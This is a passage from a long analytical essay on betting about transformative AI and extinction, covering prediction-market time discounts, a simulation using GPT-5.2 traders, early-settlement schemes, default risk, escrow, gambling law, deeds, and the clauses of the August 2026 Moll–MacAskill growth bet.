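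Page and Clemen (2013) reach the same conclusion in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* by working out which traders stay out of the market. Suppose traders will accept the wait only if they expect to get back 10 per cent more than they put in. At a price of 80 cents, only people who think the event is more than 88 per cent likely will buy, and only people who put it below 78 per cent will sell. The wait deters more potential buyers than sellers, so the price falls.

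In 512,612 transactions across 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade, events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3 per cent of the time, and events priced at 80 cents happened 87.4 per cent of the time. Prices were therefore too close to 50 cents, and this bias was stronger when a market had more than 100 days left to run.

Maresca suggests that much of the apparent mispricing in distant markets may be genuine uncertainty. That doesn't explain these figures very well, because people who know little can still be well calibrated. They should give fewer events an 80 per cent chance, but those events should still happen about 80 per cent of the time.

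Waiting costs probably don't fully explain the bias, though. It was much worse in political markets, where events priced at 20 cents happened only 10.9 per cent of the time, and Page and Clemen could not say why. People also bought contracts priced above 95 cents with a year or more to run, although a savings account at 5 per cent would have paid more. Some may have enjoyed gambling or wanted to move the price.

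For months in 2025, Polymarket traders could pay about 96 cents for a contract that would pay $1 if Jesus Christ did not return that year. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, point out that this price needn't mean anybody gave the Second Coming a 4 per cent chance. A buyer would earn about 4.2 per cent for locking up money for most of the year, much as with a bond.

They estimated this discount from Polymarket contracts whose outcomes traders seemed to consider nearly certain. Among contracts priced at 90 cents or more, prices were further below the results in markets with longer left to run, and correcting for the discount removed between 48 and 88 per cent of that pattern. The 88 per cent figure may be too high, because they left out markets that later reversed sharply. Some of the discount could also reflect reasonable doubt about events that happened to turn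 out as expected. Still, a price of 4 cents on an AI event several years away is weak evidence that traders think it has a 4 per cent chance.

### Four hundred simulated markets

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, partly to deal with this problem. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no market that had paid interest for two years had settled, so he simulated such markets.

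Each simulated market had ten traders, all copies of OpenAI's model GPT-5.2. Maresca told five that they had a high tolerance for risk and five that they had a medium tolerance, and gave each $10,000. The event had a true probability of 5 per cent in half the markets and 95 per cent in the other half. The traders didn't know the true probability, but each saw the results of 200 random draws made with it. For example, one trader saw 12 successes and estimated the probability at about 6 per cent.

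The traders bought and sold contracts for ten rounds and then divided their remaining cash between a safe asset that earned 4 per cent a year and a risky one with an expected return of 10 per cent. The event settled after either four days or two years. In half the markets, traders also earned 4 per cent a year on the market value of their contracts. Maresca ran each of the four combinations 100 times.

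| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 4 days, interest | 2 years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the last price, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Total trading per market | $135,239 | $120,057 | $143,590 | $157,395 |
| Final gap between the best offers to buy and sell, in cents | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.3 |

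The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error without interest but only 0.12 with it, so interest removed about 83 per cent of the effect. Antweiler's model, which Maresca extended to fit the experiment, had predicted a bias of about 6 points.

The 83 per cent figure is less reliable than it seems because it depends on using the last trade as the market's price. When Maresca used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, the longer wait added only 0.40 points in the final round, and neither this effect nor the improvement from interest was statistically significant. But the rise in participation, from 17 to 62 per cent of wealth, is far too large to be due to chance.

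Simulated traders are useful here because the experimenter knows the true probability and can give everyone equally good information whether the event is four days or two years away, which is impossible with real elections. But these traders didn't wait two years. They had no rent to pay and no reason to fear that the exchange would close, and their instructions told them exactly what they could earn elsewhere. Since they were all the same model, the 400 markets show precisely how GPT-5.2 responds to such instructions, but give a much vaguer idea of how people would.

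Maresca also left out cautious traders because they hardly ever traded in early trials. A long wait would probably discourage these people most, so the experiment may understate the problem. Prices also became less accurate as the rounds went on in all four versions. The experiment is good evidence that paying interest draws more money into distant markets, but it doesn't show that the bias in real markets is under one point.

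### What the exchanges pay

In December 2026 Kalshi pays 3.50 per cent a year on cash and open positions, down from 4.05 per cent at launch. To qualify, customers must be in the United States and keep an average balance of at least $250. Polymarket pays 4.00 per cent, but only on selected markets. In March 2026 there were 13 of these, on elections, political leaders and the war in Ukraine, so bets on AI did not earn this rate.

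Both companies can change their rates at any time, so the interest is hard to count on for a bet that runs until 2033. They also pay interest on a position's current value, not its purchase price. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 cents earns interest on $250, though she paid $500.

Page and Clemen had already found that interest at bank rates didn't fix the problem on Intrade, which paid it on balances above $20,000. They suggest that good traders can earn much more by making a series of short bets with the same money. Gebele and Matthes find that nearly certain contracts trade closer to $1 on Kalshi than on Polymarket. Interest should have this effect, but the two exchanges differ in many other ways. Gebele and Matthes also warn that paying interest on selected markets could make the others worse. A trader can buy both sides of a selected market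 and collect 4 per cent with little risk, so an AI market that pays no interest has to offer a higher return to attract the same money.

Another advantage of exchanges over private bets is that traders can leave early. The blogger TheZvi, who has run prediction markets, gives the example of someone who buys at 50 per cent in a market that settles in twenty years. If the price reaches 75 per cent after a year and enough people are trading, the buyer can sell at a profit.

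### Letting the stakes grow in a private bet

Many private bets on AI adjust the stakes for consumer prices. If prices rise 3 per cent a year, an unadjusted $400 will buy in seven years what $325 buys today. Ada's $100 loses value in the same proportion, so inflation makes the bet smaller without changing the break-even probability, unless the trigger affects prices.

Adjusting for inflation doesn't make up for the return that locked-away money could have earned elsewhere. A third party who holds $500 in cash also can't pay out more than $500, even if the agreement links the payout to prices. The pot therefore has to be in something that grows. The next table shows the longest time that money could be locked up in a bet that, on some terms, suits both Ada, who puts the probability at 30 per cent, and Ben, who puts it at 5 per cent. It assumes that the winner gets the whole pot, including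 any interest, and all returns are before inflation.

| What the money would otherwise earn | Pot earns nothing | Pot earns 3.5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% a year | 6.5 years | No limit |
| 5% a year | 4.6 years | 15.5 years |
| 8% a year | 2.9 years | 5.2 years |

Interest at Kalshi's rate makes up for the wait if a bettor would otherwise keep the money in a savings account, but does much less for one who would otherwise own shares. If both bettors would have held the same index fund, they can put the pot in that fund. Neither then loses any return by waiting, and the break-even probability returns to 20 per cent. This doesn't work for a bettor with credit card debt at 20 per cent interest, who would do better to pay that off first.

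Long Bets, a service that the Long Now Foundation started in 2002 to encourage long-term thinking, does something rather different. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, which dates from 2017, sets out the rules:

- The person who makes the prediction pays a $50 fee.
- Both sides stake the same amount, at least $200, for at least two years.
- The foundation invests the money and keeps half of any growth.
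- The winner's chosen charity gets the stakes and the other half of the growth.

Suppose Ada and Ben each stake $1,000 for ten years and the fund grows by 7 per cent a year. The $2,000 becomes $3,934. The foundation keeps $967, and the winner's charity gets $2,967. If Ada had invested her $1,000 for the charity herself, it would have received $1,967. Winning gains her charity $1,000 and losing costs it $1,967, so she needs to be about 66 per cent sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. For a 32-year bet, she would need to be about 90 per cent sure.

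In practice the terms were probably worse, because the foundation invested cautiously. If the charity's money grows at only 3 per cent a year, which *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* calls optimistic, Ada needs to be 73 per cent sure of winning to take a ten-year bet. She should refuse a bet longer than about 18 years even if she is certain she will win.

The investor Warren Buffett and the fund manager Ted Seides avoided this in the best-known Long Bet, which was on whether an index fund would beat hedge funds. They put about $640,000 into a US Treasury bond instead of leaving it with the foundation, and later moved it into shares of Buffett's own company.

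The rule about equal stakes is an even bigger obstacle for bets on AI. Ada and Ben disagree strongly, but both think the trigger is less than 50 per cent likely, so no even bet on it can suit them both. In the roughly fifteen years to February 2017, people registered only 29 bets. One of these, for $20,000, was on whether a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029.

### Settling before the answer is known

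Growing stakes make a long wait cheaper but no shorter. Tamay Besiroglu (2022), in *Tamay's Shortform*, proposed a way to bet on a distant question and settle within a few years. It works like this:

1. The two sides agree on odds and stakes as usual.
2. After five years, each gives a current probability to a trusted third party, who announces both at once.
3. The bettors can then close the bet. The payment depends on how far the average of the two reports is from the odds they first agreed.
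4. Each must accept further bets from the other at the probability he or she has just reported, on either side of the question and up to an agreed size.
5. If the bet stays open, they repeat this every five years.

Besiroglu wrote that "either bettor" could "unanimously back out", so it isn't clear whether one bettor can close the bet alone. The bettors would have to specify this in their contract.

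Ada and Ben agreed on a break-even probability of 20 per cent, with $500 at stake between them. Suppose that after five years Ben reports 30 per cent and Ada reports 50. The average is 40, so Ben pays Ada

500 × (0.40 − 0.20) = $100.

Under the same formula, Ada wins $400 if the average is 100 per cent and loses $100 if it is zero, as in the original bet.

Ada estimates that her side of the bet is worth 500 × 0.50 − 100, or $150, while Ben expects the bet to cost him only $50. Each would therefore rather wait than settle for $100, unless finishing early is worth at least $50 to them. It may well be worth that much to someone who needs the money before AI makes it useless.

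The obvious danger is that Ada and Ben will lie. If there were no further bets, Ada would report 100 per cent and Ben would report zero. The average would be 50 per cent, and Ben would owe $150 whatever either of them believed.

A further bet can make lying unprofitable if its pot is large enough. If Ada reports 90 per cent instead of 50, the average rises by 20 points and she gets an extra $100. But Ben can then make her bet on the trigger at 90 per cent. If the new bet has a total pot of $400, she has to risk $360 to win $40 on something she thinks is 50–50, so she expects to lose $160. With a pot of only $100, she would expect to lose $40 and would still profit from lying. She breaks even when the new pot is $250, half the original.

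A very large second bet tempts people to lie in the other direction. Suppose the new pot is $400 and Ada has guessed that Ben's figure is 30 per cent. If she reports 35 per cent instead of her true 50, she gives up $37.50 of the settlement. But Ben will still want to bet against the trigger, so she can bet on it at 35 per cent, for an expected gain of $60. This is risky, because if she reported 25, Ben could bet *on* the trigger at that price, and she would expect to lose $100 on the new bet. Besiroglu wanted further bets to be "a non-trivial fraction" of the first one. For two people who care only about expected dollars, a second pot about half the size of the original leaves the least reason to lie in either direction.

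The commenter MichaelStJules raised a different problem. Money can change hands even if neither bettor has changed their mind. If Ada still believes 30 per cent after five years and Ben still believes 5, the average is 17.5 and Ada owes Ben $12.50. If they had first agreed on 10 per cent, Ben would owe Ada $37.50. Besiroglu replied that in any bet the side with the better odds expects to do better. That is a fair defence, but an onlooker could still mistake the payment for evidence about AI. The bettors could prevent this by publishing their starting probabilities along with the later ones.

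Another commenter, Dagon, doubted that two people who each think the other irrational would move closer to the truth on a question that nothing has yet tested. Dagon would look for shorter-term events they disagree about and bet on those. This is better advice when such events exist, because a result can show that both bettors were wrong, whereas an average of their opinions can't. Besiroglu meant his procedure for people who have looked for such events and found none.

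The procedure may also keep the bettors involved for longer than they hope. Ada could collect her $100 and immediately have to lock up more money in a new bet with Ben that runs for years. Besiroglu saw this as a reason for the two sides to reach agreement, since people who assign the same probability have nothing left to bet on, but it could equally be a reason to pretend to agree.

The procedure fails for bets on extinction. Ada could only lose money on a further bet that humanity will die out, so she has a strong incentive to report a probability near zero, however likely she thinks it is. A prepaid bet suits her better.

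None of this machinery is necessary when one side is convinced it will lose and simply pays early, as Barnett and Besiroglu did.

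## Making sure the loser pays

Barnett and Besiroglu paid early, but they owed only $500 on each bet and had offered the bets publicly under their own names. A loser who owes more, or who bet privately, has more reason to default.

Suppose Ben loses and owes Ada D dollars. If he refuses to pay, he damages his good name, which is worth N to him, and he has to live with having cheated, which he would pay C to avoid. Ada may also sue. Call her chance of winning and collecting *e*, and the legal costs Ben would then owe on top of the debt K. If Ben simply compares costs, he pays when

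D < N + C + *e*(D + K).

Suppose N is $15,000, C is $5,000, and Ada can't sue because they bet on their honour. Ben then pays any debt below $20,000. At their usual odds of 4 to 1, Ada can safely risk $250 to win $1,000 from him. If she risks $25,000 to win $100,000, he comes out $80,000 ahead by not paying. He might pay if she could sue. If she had a 70 per cent chance of collecting the debt plus $20,000 in costs, defaulting would cost him $84,000 on average in court. Adding the $20,000 for N and C brings the total to $104,000, slightly more than the debt, so he would narrowly prefer to pay.

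Ada can't see N or C, so she has to guess how likely Ben is to pay. She thinks the trigger is 30 per cent likely, so at 4 to 1 she needs at least a 58 per cent chance that he will pay if he loses, whatever the stakes. She will find that much easier to believe if he would owe $1,000 than if he would owe $100,000.

A long wait makes default more likely. If Ben has left the field by 2033 and his reputation among AI forecasters is worth only $3,000 to him, the largest debt he will pay on his honour drops from $20,000 to $8,000. He may also have gone bankrupt. Grilo expected to receive 90 per cent of what Colbourn owed him after 3.67 years. If the missing 10 per cent reflects a constant risk of default, that risk is about 2.8 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of default over the thirteen years of Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky would be 31 per cent.

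It also matters whether the loser still has the money, because D is what it costs him to raise the payment. If Ben has spent his savings and has to borrow on a credit card, paying a $10,000 debt might cost him $14,000. If nobody will lend to him, he can't pay even if he is honest, and winning in court won't help Ada.

The formula is too pessimistic in one way, since N and C probably grow with the debt. Cheating someone out of $100,000 is worse than cheating them out of $1,000, and more people will hear about it. But nobody can lose more reputation than they have, and the same reputation may back several debts. If Ben owes $15,000 to each of ten people, defaulting on all of them may damage his reputation little more than defaulting on one. Colbourn has made deals with at least Grilo, bruce and Caplan, and has offered to go up to $250,000. He says he has significant investments and could sell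 a rental house if necessary, so these debts may be no trouble to him. Still, anyone who relies on a debtor's reputation should ask who else is relying on it.

### Climate bettors who didn't pay

People have been betting on global warming for longer than on AI, and collecting the winnings has sometimes been a problem. In 2005 the climate scientist James Annan offered to bet $10,000 that the years 2012 to 2017 would be warmer than 1998 to 2003. Two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, accepted and lost. *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* (Waldman, 2018) reports Annan's account that they wouldn't pay and that Bashkirtsev wanted a new bet for $100,000 instead. Annan turned it down because he didn't expect to be paid for that one either. He wrote that the risk of not being paid had been "the biggest uncertainty right from the start", but he had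 hoped they would care more about their professional reputations than the money.

More than two years later, they still hadn't answered his emails, according to *Don't climate bet against the house* (Gavin, 2021), a post on a blog by climate scientists. The post also describes trouble collecting on other bets. The blogger Pierre Gosselin and some of his readers bet that the 2010s would be no warmer than the decade before, with the money going to charity. Gosselin and some of the readers paid, but many didn't. Zeke Hausfather reckons that the forecaster Joe Bastardi owes him four or five steak dinners.

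Small stakes don't guarantee payment. N in the formula may have been close to zero for some of these losers, because the people whose opinion they cared about didn't think worse of them for not paying. Other losers did pay. Hugh Ellsaesser paid James Hansen $100 in January 1991, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich sent the economist Julian Simon a cheque for $576.07 after losing a bet on metal prices. We can't estimate a default rate from these cases, because winners who aren't paid have more reason to write about their bets.

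Gavin concludes that bets can't separate sincere claims from insincere ones if people bet without escrow and never intend to pay. That seems right for bets between hostile strangers, which is a problem for Colbourn because he originally wanted to bet with "enemies, not friends", and in particular with an "e/acc", someone who wants AI development to speed up. Such an opponent's friends may cheer if he refuses to pay. Grilo is a much safer counterparty, partly because he and Colbourn belong to the same community.

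Reputation is even less effective at making the loser pay when the loser is anonymous. Scott Alexander announced in *Open Thread 446* that he had won $250,000 in a bet on whether new evidence about the origin of COVID would change superforecasters' minds, and that the other side prefers to remain anonymous. A winner who has promised to keep the loser's name secret can't shame the loser in public, so a bet like this needs money in escrow or a go-between whom both sides trust.

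### A debtor who expects the end

In a prepaid bet, the pessimist has to decide long before the due date whether to keep enough money to repay. Suppose she owes D, has a probability *s* of surviving until then, and can't be sued. If she spends the money now, she enjoys it for certain, but she suffers the shame of default only if the world survives. She therefore has a selfish reason to keep the money only if

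D < *s*(N + C).

With N + C still at $20,000, shame alone secures a debt of up to $10,000 if she thinks survival is 50 per cent likely, but only $2,000 if she thinks it is 10 per cent likely. A creditor should therefore worry most about the people most eager to take the bet, because they think survival is least likely.

One commenter on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* claimed that betting on doom can't be good for the pessimist unless she plans to spend all her money before the debt falls due. Colbourn replied that this would suit only "an immoral sociopath" who didn't care what people thought of a broken promise. Another commenter, Sasha, didn't see why spending everything would be irrational. Sasha argued that to a selfish person, a couple of years with a bad reputation would hardly matter compared with extinction. An altruist who thought the world was almost certainly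 doomed, and that more money might save it, would in Sasha's view be crazy not to spend everything and deal with their reputation in the unlikely event of survival. This made Sasha wary of prepaying anyone.

Colbourn answered that he put the chance of doom at maybe 60 per cent and would reject this reasoning even at 90 per cent. In his view, "it's this kind of attitude that has got us into this whole mess", because people who destroy what everyone shares for short-term gain are creating the risk. Breaking his promise would make him part of the problem he campaigns against.

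I find this fairly convincing about Colbourn, because he has asked the public to trust his warnings, and cheating a donor would embarrass both him and PauseAI. I don't find it convincing about pessimists in general, since it is easy to promise in 2024 to pay in 2028.

Grilo had a different reason for confidence. He had wondered whether Colbourn might keep the money to reduce AI risk further, but he expected the world to look about as risky at the end of the bet as at the start, so Colbourn wouldn't be much more worried. This relies on Grilo's own forecast, which is what they disagree about. If AI looks far more frightening in January 2028, spending another €20,000 on the campaign will seem most urgent to Colbourn just when he owes it to Grilo. Colbourn reported in *Greg Colbourn's Shortform* that he donated $180,000 to PauseAI's US and global organisations. A creditor could take this as a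 sign that he means what he says, but could also worry that it leaves him less money to repay his debts.

Locking up the whole repayment would remove the temptation but, as Ada's example showed, it also removes the pessimist's reason to bet. Locking up only part is better, but helps less than one might hope. Grilo needed 60 per cent of the €20,000, or €12,000, to do as well as his share fund. To guarantee that, Colbourn would have to put about €10,000 in the same fund, which is everything Grilo had paid, so Colbourn would have raised no extra money for his cause.

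They can do better if Grilo trusts Colbourn a little. If Grilo thinks there is a 50% chance that Colbourn will pay whatever isn't secured, about €3,300 in the fund is enough for Grilo to break even on average, and the bet still adds about €6,700 to what Colbourn can spend right away.

### What the safeguards cost

Colbourn considered most of the possible safeguards. He preferred to rely on his public reputation because he valued it more than the sums he was betting. He admitted, though, that he couldn't expect people to take his word for that.

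| Safeguard | What it costs | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Almost nothing if the bet is public | Large debts, many debts, and losers whose friends don't mind |
| Escrow | Fees and some or all of the return on the money | A dishonest or bankrupt holder |
| Cryptocurrency worth more than the debt | A large sum out of use for years | A very deep crash, faulty software, or a wrong report of the result |
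| A charge on a house | Legal work, and less room to borrow elsewhere | Lenders with an earlier claim, or a court that rejects the debt itself |
| A trusted third person | A favour, and possibly a friendship | That person's death, bias or lack of money |
| Payment by instalments | The pessimist has the money for less time | Default on the later instalments |
| Donations in place of cash | The winner can't spend the winnings | A loser who would rather fund another cause |
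| Heirs' liability | Almost nothing | An estate with no money in it |

Escrow works well when the wait is short. In early December 2020, one of Gavin's readers bet $1,000 on who would become US president the next month. A neutral third party held cashier's checks, which a bank pays from its own funds, and the reader got paid. The same reader had also won a couple of $100 bets on temperatures and was still waiting for that money. Lost interest hardly matters over seven weeks, but over seven years it can make a bet pointless, as it did with Ada and Ben's $500 in cash. The holder can avoid this by investing the money.

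With cryptocurrency, a smart contract can do the holding. This is a program that keeps coins and releases them when certain conditions are met. Coins can lose most of their value, so the debtor has to deposit much more than the debt. To secure D against a fall of a fraction *f*, the deposit must be at least

D/(1 − *f*).

For Colbourn's €20,000 and a possible fall of 75 per cent, the deposit would be €80,000. He called this kind of deposit massively overcollateralised and pointed out that he would lose the use of it. He would get most of the coins back, though, so the cost to him is smaller than the size of the deposit suggests. The program replaces the escrow agent, but a judge still has to tell it who won.

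A house avoids much of this waste because the owner can live in it or rent it out while it secures the debt. One commenter would have considered betting $1,000 to $10,000 against Colbourn if a building or something similar had secured the debt. Colbourn asked whether anyone knew a watertight way to do this, because someone who had consulted a lawyer had told him that such a contract wouldn't be enforceable. For a debt of a few thousand dollars, the lawyers might cost more than the protection is worth.

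Besides holding money, a trusted third person can guarantee the debt. If a mutual friend promises to pay Ada if Ben refuses, Ben would be cheating a friend rather than a stranger, which raises C. The friend needs enough money to make the promise credible and should know how much they might have to pay.

Instalments limit what the optimist can lose. Sasha noted that they make sense for a debtor who will earn the money along the way. But a pessimist who lives on investments has no such income, and if she is acting on her beliefs, she shouldn't have much left near the end.

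Bettors can also divide the bet itself. A Swedish blogger, Per Welander, and another of Gavin's readers agreed to bet on warming over four five-year periods, with higher stakes each time because the early results would be mostly noise. Each man won once. Then Welander died, and because they had not arranged for anyone to take over, the two largest bets were cancelled. A clause binding both estates could have saved those bets. But heirs who never agreed to a bet have little reason to feel ashamed of ignoring it, so such a clause is much stronger if the debt is also legally binding.

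Colbourn thought that donations made trust easier, and Grilo's experience supports him. Grilo found that paying PauseAI felt much like his usual donations and was easier to justify to his family than paying a person. He also took Colbourn's altruism as a sign that Colbourn would pay. The first two reasons make a default less painful for Grilo, but they don't make it less likely.

### Whether a court would help

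In Great Britain, a private bet can create an ordinary legal debt. Under section 335 of the *Gambling Act 2005*, the fact that a contract relates to gambling "shall not prevent its enforcement". The Act also repealed older rules, including one from 1845 that made gaming contracts void. The change applies in England, Wales and Scotland, but not in Northern Ireland, and only to bets made on or after 1 September 2007. A British court therefore couldn't reject the contract that used Colbourn's house as security merely because it was a bet, though it might have other reasons to.

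The official notes to the *Gambling Act 2005* explain that a gambling contract can still be void for the same reasons as any other contract, such as mistake, illegality or lack of intention. Lack of intention is the obvious danger for bets on AI. Two people who agree on terms in a comment thread may never have meant to create a legal debt, and the loser could cite jokes in the thread as evidence. A loser could also point to wording like that in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, which calls the August 2026 bet "an honor commitment backed by reputation". Bettors who want to be able to enforce a bet in court should write that they intend the agreement to be legally binding.

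American bettors are subject to state law, which in some states is much less helpful. New York's *Illegal wagers, bets and stakes* (2014), a section of its General Obligations Law, makes unlawful any wager that depends on an "unknown or contingent event whatever". A bet on transformative AI would almost certainly fit this description. A companion section, *Contracts on account of money or property wagered, bet or staked* (2014), makes such contracts void, so *e* in the formula falls to zero.

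New York law also undermines escrow. Under *Property staked may be recovered* (2014), anyone who pays or deposits money on a prohibited bet can sue the winner or the stakeholder to get it back. On its face, this lets Ben put $400 in escrow, lose, and then demand the $400 from whoever is holding it, so a sensible escrow agent would refuse to hold the money. An optimist who has prepaid might also use the rule to try to recover the original sum from the pessimist, though not the premium.

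The North Carolina General Assembly's *Gaming and betting contracts void* sets out a rule in almost the same words. It covers conveyances and assurances as well as contracts, so a mortgage that Ben gave Ada to secure the bet would probably be void too. So would a promise to repay money he borrowed to bet with. The state makes exceptions for licensed sports betting and for pooled betting on races, but neither covers a private bet on AI.

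A pessimist and an optimist could describe their prepaid bet as a loan that need not be repaid if humanity goes extinct. That may be accurate, but it could bring the deal under lending rules, and many states cap interest rates. Colbourn's rate of 21 per cent a year after inflation might well exceed the cap.

Even a valid debt may not be worth suing for. Nobody will hire a lawyer to collect Yudkowsky's $200. If the bettors live in different countries, the winner may have to win a case in one place and then collect the money in another. The bettors can choose which country's or state's law applies, but a local court may ignore their choice if it considers the bet illegal. For stakes of $100,000, an hour of advice from a lawyer in each bettor's jurisdiction is cheap compared with the amount at risk.

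### The conditional gift deed

Colbourn and bruce's 2025 agreement was partly an attempt at something more enforceable than a wager. In return for $5,000 from bruce, Colbourn promised to pay bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, as long as more than a billion people were alive. Counting from March 2025, bruce would earn about 21 per cent a year after inflation, almost exactly what Colbourn had promised Grilo.

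Bruce takes less risk than Grilo, though, because of the instalments. After the first instalment, bruce would have recovered 62.5 per cent of the $5,000 and could lose at most $1,875 of it. To do as well as a share fund that earned 5 per cent, bruce would then need only a 54 per cent chance of receiving the second instalment.

It isn't clear whether Colbourn paid the first instalment. The money was due, since about eight billion people were alive in July 2026. People seldom announce that they have paid a debt, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show whether Colbourn paid. But Grilo has to wait until January 2028 for his own €20,000, and knowing whether Colbourn paid bruce eighteen months earlier would help him judge his chances of being paid. An agreement like this should require both sides to announce each payment.

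Bruce published a template so that others could make similar deals. The main legal advantage of a deed in England and Wales is that it can bind someone who gets nothing in return. An ordinary contract needs consideration, which the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law there, describes in general terms as payment. The technical definition also includes a loss that the other side takes on, so bruce's $5,000 might count even though it went to PauseAI US. But Colbourn could argue that the two of them simply made separate gifts. That argument wouldn't help him with a deed, which the law firm Michelmores explains is enforceable even against a party who receives no consideration.

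A deed is easy to make. Under the *Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989*, the document must make clear that it is a deed, and the person making it must sign in front of a witness, who attests the signature. The person making the deed must also "deliver" it, which means showing an intention to be bound. These steps should make it much harder for a loser to claim later that the bet was a joke. The Law Commission plans to review whether deeds are still fit for purpose and whether smart contracts could meet the requirements, so anyone who uses the template in a few years should check the rules again.

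A deed is probably less useful to an American bettor. A judge in New York could ignore the title and decide that payments that depend on the world's population are a wager, and so void. Bruce describes the template as the most accessible option rather than the most enforceable one, and warns that it is no guarantee. A deed also doesn't help if the loser has no money left to pay.

Calling the payment a gift may create a new problem. In *Tran v Hoang* (Victorian Reports, 2025), an Australian case from 2022, a deed stated that one party "shall expressly and irrevocably gift" a fixed sum. That party died, and the executor won in the lower court. The Court of Appeal then had to consider whether the unpaid sum was a debt or just an incomplete gift, and whether anyone could get damages without evidence of a loss.

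The last of these issues could be serious for bets that pay charities. If Colbourn failed to send $4,375 to a charity of bruce's choice, the charity would be short of money, and bruce might struggle to show any personal loss. A safer deed would state that Colbourn owes bruce a fixed sum as a debt on a fixed date, and can discharge it by paying a charity bruce names.

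## The August 2026 growth bet, clause by clause

The largest public bet on transformative AI has none of the protections in Colbourn and bruce's deed. Five people agreed to it on X in about two days, without a deposit, a witness or a named judge. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the bet on 14 August 2026, and the philosopher William MacAskill answered with draft terms the same day. On 15 August Moll posted a clause about recessions, MacAskill posted one about who counts as a person, and Moll announced the final agreement. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* records the posts and the terms.

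Moll was betting against a kind of prediction common inside AI companies. Moll and Imas cite a widely shared post, endorsed by Elon Musk, in which the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas recommended "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s. They take this to mean growth of 100 per cent a year. That is a rather uncharitable reading, since two doublings in ten years would also fit Douglas's words. That would need growth of only 14.9 per cent a year, which is just too slow for the other side to win this bet.

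### Who owes what to whom

The $300,000 consists of three separate bets, all at 4 to 1.

| Expects fast growth | Doubts it | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill | Moll | $10,000 v $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | Andrew Ho | $25,000 v $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | Andrew Ho | $25,000 v $100,000 |

Ho put up two-thirds of all the money. Nobody guarantees anyone else's debt, so if Ho didn't pay, Albanie and Cohen would have no claim on Moll.

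The sums may have changed since August. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Arnold Kling wrote on 9 November that Moll would either owe $80,000 or receive $20,000. The article puts the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. Both sums are double those in the August terms, which would make sense if Patel had made a second $10,000 bet against Moll. But the August terms mention neither Patel nor Hanson, so Kling may instead have been describing a different agreement or made a mistake.

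### Fifteen per cent above the previous peak

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, inflation-adjusted US output per person is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest quarterly figure recorded up to one year before that quarter. The figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the federal agency that measures US output.

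When the economy has been growing steadily, the previous peak is simply the figure from a year earlier, and the test is ordinary yearly growth. The two differ after a recession. In this example output per person starts at 100, collapses and then recovers:

| First quarter of | Output per person | Change on a year earlier | Compared with the previous peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 100 | | |
| 2029 | 84 | −16% | −16% |
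| 2030 | 98 | +17% | −2% |

Under a simple test of yearly growth, MacAskill's side would win in 2030 even though Americans would be poorer than two years earlier. Moll's clause prevents this by measuring growth from a previous peak. Barnett's bets with Sanders and Caplan do the same, but they require 30 per cent growth.

The clause can also delay a deserved win. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 90, and AI then makes it grow at 20 per cent a year. After four quarters it is 108, only 8 per cent above the old peak. After six quarters it is about 118, and MacAskill's side wins. The win comes half a year late if the boom continues, but MacAskill's side loses the bet if the boom lasts only a year or 2033 ends too soon. This drawback seems acceptable because the clause excludes recoveries.

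A bigger limitation is that the trigger depends on the growth rate and ignores the level of output. If output per person grew by 14 per cent a year for seven years, Americans would be two and a half times as rich, and MacAskill's side would still lose. Moll and Imas themselves advise people to think about levels before growth rates, noting that being twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year and being ten times as rich takes 16.6 per cent. A second trigger, such as output per person reaching 60 per cent above its 2026 level, would have covered a long boom in which annual growth never quite reached 15 per cent.

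The trigger is also harder to reach than the 10 per cent threshold Moll uses in print, where he argues that growth above that rate is extremely unlikely. If growth reached 12 per cent in 2032, he would win the bet even though something he considered extremely unlikely had happened.

One strength of the trigger is that it settles the bet quickly. If growth of 18 per cent a year began at the start of 2030, it would first meet the test in the fourth-quarter figure, which the BEA would normally publish in January 2031. Growth of 40 per cent a year would meet it in the second-quarter figure, published in July 2030. The losers would then owe the money at once, rather than at the end of 2033.

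### What the odds require each side to believe

MacAskill's side risks $60,000 to win $240,000, so its break-even probability is 60/(60 + 240), or 20 per cent. The next table uses the earlier formula for money that changes in value.

| A dollar after explosive growth is worth | *r* | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.5 | 33% |
| The same | 1 | 20% |
| Twice as much | 2 | 11% |

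Someone with an *r* of 0.5 would need odds of 8 to 1 to bring the break-even probability back to 20 per cent.

Because the bet settles early, *r* may be higher than people expect. When MacAskill's side wins, the average American is only about 15 per cent richer. If the winner's spending has risen by the same amount, *r* is about 0.87 with a risk aversion of 1 and 0.57 with a risk aversion of 4, which makes the break-even probability 22 or 30 per cent respectively. The break-even probability would be higher for a winner who planned to save the money until the economy had doubled again, and lower for one who had just lost a job to AI.

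The same numbers apply in reverse to Moll and Ho. If $100,000 will be worth half as much to Ho after explosive growth, he should accept the bet as long as he thinks the chance of such growth is below 33 per cent. So an onlooker can't conclude from the odds that Ho puts the chance below 20 per cent.

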